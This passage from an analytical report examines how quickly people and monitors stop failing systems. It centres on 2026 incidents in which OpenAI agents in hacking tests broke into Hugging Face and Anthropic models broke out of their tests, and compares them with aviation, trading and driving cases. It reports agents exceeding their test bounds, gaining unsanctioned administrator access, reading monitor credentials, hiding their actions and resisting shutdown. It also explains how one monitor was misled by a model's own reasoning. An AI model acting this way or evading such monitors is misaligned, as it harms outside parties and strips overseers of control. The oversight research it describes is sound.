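OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the tests in this incident. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That alert would have come by the early hours of 10 July, at least nine days before the one that led to the stop. A day would have been plenty of time under the new 30-minute rule, if the people who received the alert had taken it seriously.

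Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor, concentrating on the three incidents it had found in July.

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions live | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Hacking safeguards from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Automated review from Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that check the chain of thought afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident, caught the others |

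The miss is worrying because Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most concerning of the four. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was being done. The monitor had the evidence but misinterpreted it, much as OpenAI's leaders did after the outage. A monitor that relies on a model's own explanation can repeat the model's mistakes.

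These results probably overstate how well the monitors would handle a new kind of incident. The companies already knew what had happened, and OpenAI had used that knowledge to improve its monitoring for the same types of behaviour. Neither company gives a false-alarm rate for these results, so readers cannot tell how many harmless runs the monitors would also have interrupted.

Safeguards built for customers have another drawback in hacking tests, because one that blocks hacking in general would halt the test even if every agent stayed within bounds. OpenAI says its own customer safeguards would have flagged the models' ExploitGym work as unsafe. A useful monitor has to distinguish the hacking that a test calls for from an attack on something outside the test. OpenAI's on-call staff had to make the same distinction on 27 June.

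OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if the staff it pages do not answer within a short time, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. These changes would help when people are asleep or slow to respond, but not when the monitor misses the problem.

### What outsiders could check

The companies supplied nearly all the times given for the warnings and stops, and they have an interest in how their decisions look. The two accounts OpenAI published on 26 August differ slightly in tone. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says they "should have". Neither explains why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

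Anthropic considerably changed its account of its incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that its earlier claims had been too strong. The correction is to the company's credit, but it also shows that first accounts of such incidents can be wrong about important points.

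METR's investigation provides some independent evidence about what OpenAI's agents did, but very little about how people responded. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July and to seven agreed questions, none of which concerned its response. They therefore did not assess the decision of 27 June or the restart of 7 July, and the alert of 19 July came after the period they could examine.

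OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. Because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR warns that the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

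Air crash investigators generally have more freedom. After the Uber crash in Tempe, for example, the NTSB, which also investigates air crashes, examined the company's supervision of its operators as well as the car's software. Investigators conducting a similar inquiry at OpenAI would have asked who received each warning, whom they told and why the tests continued.

METR's later agreement with Anthropic is broader. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. The investigation covers all four incidents, and the initial term is eight weeks, with an option to extend.

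## What the cases share and how far they apply to advanced AI

OpenAI's staff had about six weeks to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, while drivers on Volvo's test track had about three seconds to avoid an obstacle. The table compares these and other cases, measuring both the time budget and the stopping time from the first warning.

| Case | First warning | Time budget | Stopping time | Who or what stopped it | Stop rate |
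|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Emails at 8:01 | 1 h 29 min before trading began | About 2 h 14 min | Staff | None |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Warning box | Under a minute before selling began | About 14 min | Automatic limits, then the trader | None |
| Milford Haven, 1994 | Upset after a storm | About 5 hours | No stop | Nobody | None |
| Halden simulator, three faults | Clear, masked or false readings | 5 to 25 min, set by researchers | Varied | Crews | 93%, 50% and 0% |
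| Boeing 737 MAX, three flights | First nose-down trim | Not established | Over 2 min, 38 s, no stop | Two crews, one of which landed | None |
| Tesla Autopilot, 109 frontal crashes | Hazard in view | Under 2 s to over 10 s, less braking time | Too long | Nobody in time | None |
| Volvo test track | Obstacle in view | About 3 s | Varied | Drivers | 72% |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Pedestrian in view | 2 to 4 s | Steered 0.02 s before impact | Nobody in time | None |
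| Google test cars, 2014–15 | Varied | Seconds | Not published | Test drivers | 13 of 13, by simulation |
| Facebook ranking, 2021–22 | Surge of misinformation | None, harm had begun | 131 to 161 days | Engineers | None |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers' doubts | Until release | Until about 5 days after release began | Staff | None |
| Hidden defects in an agent's code | Finished code | Unlimited | 10.8 min on average when caught | Programmers | 39% |
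| Planted dangerous command, 2026 | Text of the prompt | Unlimited | Not published | Testers | 13.6% |
| PocketOS database, 2026 | None before the command | Seconds at most | No stop | Nobody | None |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Internet access in late May | About 6 weeks | 7 to 8 weeks | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's staff | None |
| Mythos 5's software package, 2026 | Publication | Under an hour | About an hour | Automatic removal | None |

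Only five rows have a stop rate. Researchers planted the failures in four of them, and in the fifth Google used simulation to determine which takeovers had prevented a collision. The rates range from 0 to 100 percent, so their average would be a poor guide to an untested system. Most of the other rows are included because a stop came too late and somebody investigated.

### Which conditions go with a timely stop

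The Halden simulator gives the best evidence that a visible fault helps. The share of crews that isolated the leak in time fell from 93 to 50 percent when the researchers masked the usual readings, even though they gave those crews five more minutes. But a visible fault isn't enough, since Volvo's drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at.

People may not use the time that a slow failure gives them. The operators at Milford Haven had hours, OpenAI had weeks, and in 19 of the Autopilot crashes the hazard was in view for at least ten seconds. These cases show that having a long time to respond offers little protection if nobody acts on the first warning. They don't show that extra time is useless, since investigators looked at them because they ended badly.

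People also need a control they know and can reach. Citigroup's trader cancelled the faulty order three and a half minutes after seeing the odd position, while Summer Yue had to run to another computer to stop her email agent. The control must also leave the system in a safe state. The Ethiopian pilots found the right switches in 38 seconds, but the switches could not undo what MCAS had already done.

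People with formal authority to override a system may have little ability to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Poland's job centres could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups for support. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines. Knight's staff similarly had no guidance on when to disconnect the router.

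The cases give mixed support to the expectation that people stop a system more readily when they would lose little by doing so. Keeping the cracking unit at Milford Haven running made some commercial sense, but OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue on 27 June even though little would have been lost by stopping it unnecessarily.

The planted command in Anthropic's study met all five conditions. The testers could read the command, had unlimited time, knew how to refuse, were allowed to, and lost almost nothing by refusing, yet 86 percent of them let it through. They probably did not expect a bad command after a series of harmless ones. Expectation seems to matter in other cases too. The Volvo drivers who reported low trust in the car all avoided crashing, and people in the laboratory caught more faults when the software's reliability kept changing. The five conditions seem to help, and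 some may be essential, but even together they do not guarantee that people will stop the system.

### Stops that people undid too soon

In several cases, a stop worked but someone then reversed it. The Ethiopian crew turned the stabiliser's power back on, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after the outage alert, and Waymo let its cars return to freeways before solving the problem with construction zones. Microsoft's staff put Tay back online by accident.

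A stop rate would count the first halt in each case as a success if it came within the time budget, even if the system was later restarted. A plan for stopping AI therefore also needs a rule for restarting it, including who decides and what evidence they need. Requiring a deliberate reset would prevent accidents like Tay's second launch, but it would not have prevented OpenAI's staff from restarting their tests, which they did on purpose.

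Deciding whether to restart software should be easier than deciding whether to stop it, because the danger has paused and there is usually time to test the repair (the Ethiopian pilots had none). But the more useful a system is, the more pressure its owner will feel to switch it back on.

### Relying on stops many times

Suppose people stop each serious failure with probability p, and whether they stop one has no bearing on whether they stop the next. The chance that they stop all of n failures is

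p × p × … × p = p<sup>n</sup>.

For p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37, so people who stop 99 percent of failures have about a 37 percent chance of stopping 100 in a row. Their chance of stopping every one drops below 50 percent at the 69th failure.

| Stop rate | All of 10 stopped | All of 100 stopped | All of 1,000 stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
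| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

At the 93 percent rate from Halden's easiest fault, people would have about a 48 percent chance of stopping ten such failures in a row. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping all of 100, they could miss only about one failure in 10,000. These calculations matter most where a single miss would be a catastrophe. If each miss loses a few hours' work, missing one in 100 may be acceptable. Halving the number of failures helps about as much as halving the share that people miss.

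Failures are seldom fully independent. Suppose a monitoring tool works on 99 days in 100, and people stop every failure on those days and none on the other day. The stop rate is still 99 percent. If all 100 failures happen on the same randomly chosen day, people have a 99 percent chance of stopping all of them and a 1 percent chance of stopping none. A perfect record is much more likely than if the failures were independent, but the rare bad day is far worse. With a stop rate of 99 percent for each failure and no assumption about how they are linked, the chance of stopping all 100 could be anything from 0 to 99 percent.

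Many failures at once can also reduce the share that people stop in time, as when alarms overwhelmed the operators at Milford Haven and requests overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff.

Links between safeguards are more clearly harmful. If a person and an automatic stop each miss one failure in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss the same failure one time in 10,000. But if half of each one's misses come from a shared cause, such as a monitor that feeds them both, they miss together about once in 200 failures, or 50 times as often. OpenAI's agents came close to creating a shared cause on 19 July, when they read secrets that included credentials for the monitoring tool.

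### Arguments for relying on human stops

AI agents can leave much better records than robots or drivers do. A company that keeps every transcript can search for failures that nobody noticed and estimate the total number of failures. No factory can make the same estimate for emergency stops. But records mostly help after the event. Anthropic had the transcripts of its models' break-ins for months before it searched them, and its first search missed one of the four incidents.

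Many digital actions are also reversible, and both Jason Lemkin and PocketOS got their deleted databases back. Copying private data can't be undone, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords but could not make its copied code private again. Reversibility is therefore a good reason to let agents edit files in a test folder, but not to give them access to secrets.

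Another argument is that AI monitors can do the constant watching, which is the part of the job people do worst, and alert a person only when something looks wrong. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the commands that 86 percent of its testers had let through. But a person who only receives alerts may still act too late, which can lose much of the benefit. If a monitor flags 89 percent of dangerous actions and staff stop 90 percent of those in time, together they stop about 80 percent.

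A monitor that wrongly reports no problem may also make people less careful. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience.

Automatic stops avoid the human delay, and people can then take their time deciding whether to restart. The evidence from exchanges and factories supports this arrangement best. But someone has to define the trigger in advance, and advanced AI can fail in ways nobody has listed. A broad trigger can cover some of these failures, for example by halting a test whenever an agent makes any connection to the internet. It will also cause more false halts, which a company can tolerate more easily in a test than in a service that hospitals use.

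### Arguments against

Speed is the most obvious argument against relying on people to stop a system, but it is a strong one only where an action is both fast and irreversible and nothing holds it back. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in about nine seconds. An action that fast can still leave people time to intervene if the host keeps deleted data for a day or the software requires approval first. Speed also explains little of what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, where harmful activity went on for hours or days.

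Advanced AI can also run as many copies. Suppose 1,000 agents each trigger one alert a day, and an alert takes ten minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts, even on an ordinary day. But a company can stop all the copies with a single order, as Waymo did with its cars on freeways, if it knows where every copy is running. OpenAI did not know this in July, and no developer can shut down copies of a model whose weights anyone can download.

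Concealment is the biggest difference from the older cases. Knight's router, MCAS and Uber's car did not try to avoid being stopped, and the people in charge still stopped them late or not at all. AI models have already tried to resist being switched off by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, according to Semafor. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes tried to hide what they had done.

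A developer can keep the controls and the records where the model cannot reach them. Network traffic and computing bills, for example, can reveal activity that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Keeping these out of reach is sensible, but agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to systems that staff had meant to keep from them. The trading and aviation cases can show how people respond to a machine that fails openly. They offer almost no evidence about how people would respond to a capable system that works against its supervisor, though it would be surprising if they did better.

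People may also come to depend on a system so heavily that they hesitate to stop it. In the earlier example, a failure would do 99 times as much harm as a needless halt, so stopping was worthwhile whenever the chance of failure was above 1 percent. If dependence makes a halt 50 times as harmful while the harm from a failure stays the same, the threshold rises to 34 percent, and even a sensible operator would wait for much stronger evidence. Companies can limit the harm from a halt by keeping backup systems, older versions and staff who can still do the work. They have to pay for these in advance, however, and will be tempted to cut them while the system is working well.

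### What laws and company rules assume

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. High-risk systems include AI used for hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products. Supervisors must be able to spot anomalies, resist relying too much on the system, override its output, and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

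The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even once they apply, the duties would not normally cover a company's internal hacking tests.

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. The sponsor's copy is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the disclosure evidently did not prompt the bill. In late August, PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the bill as in committee.

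The bill would initially cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop the system from running and shut it down. Regulators would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version. They would have to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure as well.

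The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting two other senior officials and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These include at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage from unintended behaviour, and earlier warning signs such as a system interfering with its own shutdown. An appeal would not suspend the order, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

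The definition excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It is unclear whether this exclusion would cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test but harmed a real company. Congress could clarify this by stating that the exclusion ends when a system reaches a computer outside the test.

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct, meant to guide development of its own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the code, models must never resist correction or shutdown. Any breach counts as a failure, which should discourage a model from breaking rules to finish a task. According to a Ukrainian report (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*), the code also bars models from evading control by authorised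 "people or systems", which would protect automatic stops as well as human ones.

| | EU AI Act, Article 14 | US AI Kill Switch Act | Microsoft's draft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Supervisors can detect anomalies | Companies report an incident within 15 days of learning of it | Models communicate in ways people can understand |
| Deciding | Supervisors can ignore or override the output | The secretary can order action after an incident | Authorised people keep control |
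| Acting and taking effect | A "stop" button or similar procedure | Companies can cut off users and shut the system down | Models never resist shutdown |
| Deadline for a stop | None | None, but companies must confirm it "as soon as practicable" | The code governs models rather than staff |

The American bill, Microsoft's code and Article 14 are all most specific about the last stages of a stop. The bill would ensure that a switch exists, which is worthwhile given how long OpenAI took to find every copy. But it requires no drills, and its audits come only after a company reports that it has carried out an order. Microsoft plans to use its code in training after a period of public comment, so its promise about shutdown depends on how well the training works. Of the three, Article 14 covers noticing a problem and deciding to stop most fully, but it assumes that suitable design will enable people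 to do both.

### Whether anyone tests the supervisors

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, has challenged that assumption. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found none that required anyone to test human oversight before the algorithm went into use. Green argues that people generally cannot do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He would presume that oversight is ineffective until an agency proves otherwise. In 2025 he made a similar argument about people who review Gmail account bans, pointing out that they have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

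EDPS similarly sees an "urgent need" for standard ways to measure how well oversight works. It cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 percent of cases. Like the 93 percent approval rate in Claude Code, this figure does not show how many of the recommendations were wrong. An experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending is more informative because the researchers controlled whether the AI's advice was biased. The participants were no more likely to follow fair advice than unfair advice.

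Both critics mainly discuss people who review decisions about individuals, such as who receives a benefit. Stopping a runaway agent is a different and in some ways easier task, because a deleted database is more obvious than a subtly unfair loan refusal. But their complaint still applies to the rules on stopping AI, which require a stop button or the ability to stop the system, but not evidence that people will use it in time.

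Defenders of human oversight reply that bad results often come from setting it up badly. EDPS itself adopts four conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues (2024): the supervisor needs a way to intervene, enough information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. It recommends outside audits, a second reviewer for critical decisions, and planted test cases like those in airport screening. Green also accepts that oversight can improve and does not propose simply removing it. The two sides therefore differ mainly over who has to prove what before a system goes into use.

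Green's position is stronger for systems that could do great harm, because the planted tests so far have produced such different results. The number of tests needed depends on the stop rate being claimed. If supervisors stop about 300 planted failures without a miss, the result supports a stop rate of at least 99 percent with 95 percent confidence. A company could run that many tests in a few months. Supporting a rate of 99.99 percent would take about 30,000 tests without a miss, which is a good reason to limit the harm that any one missed failure can do.
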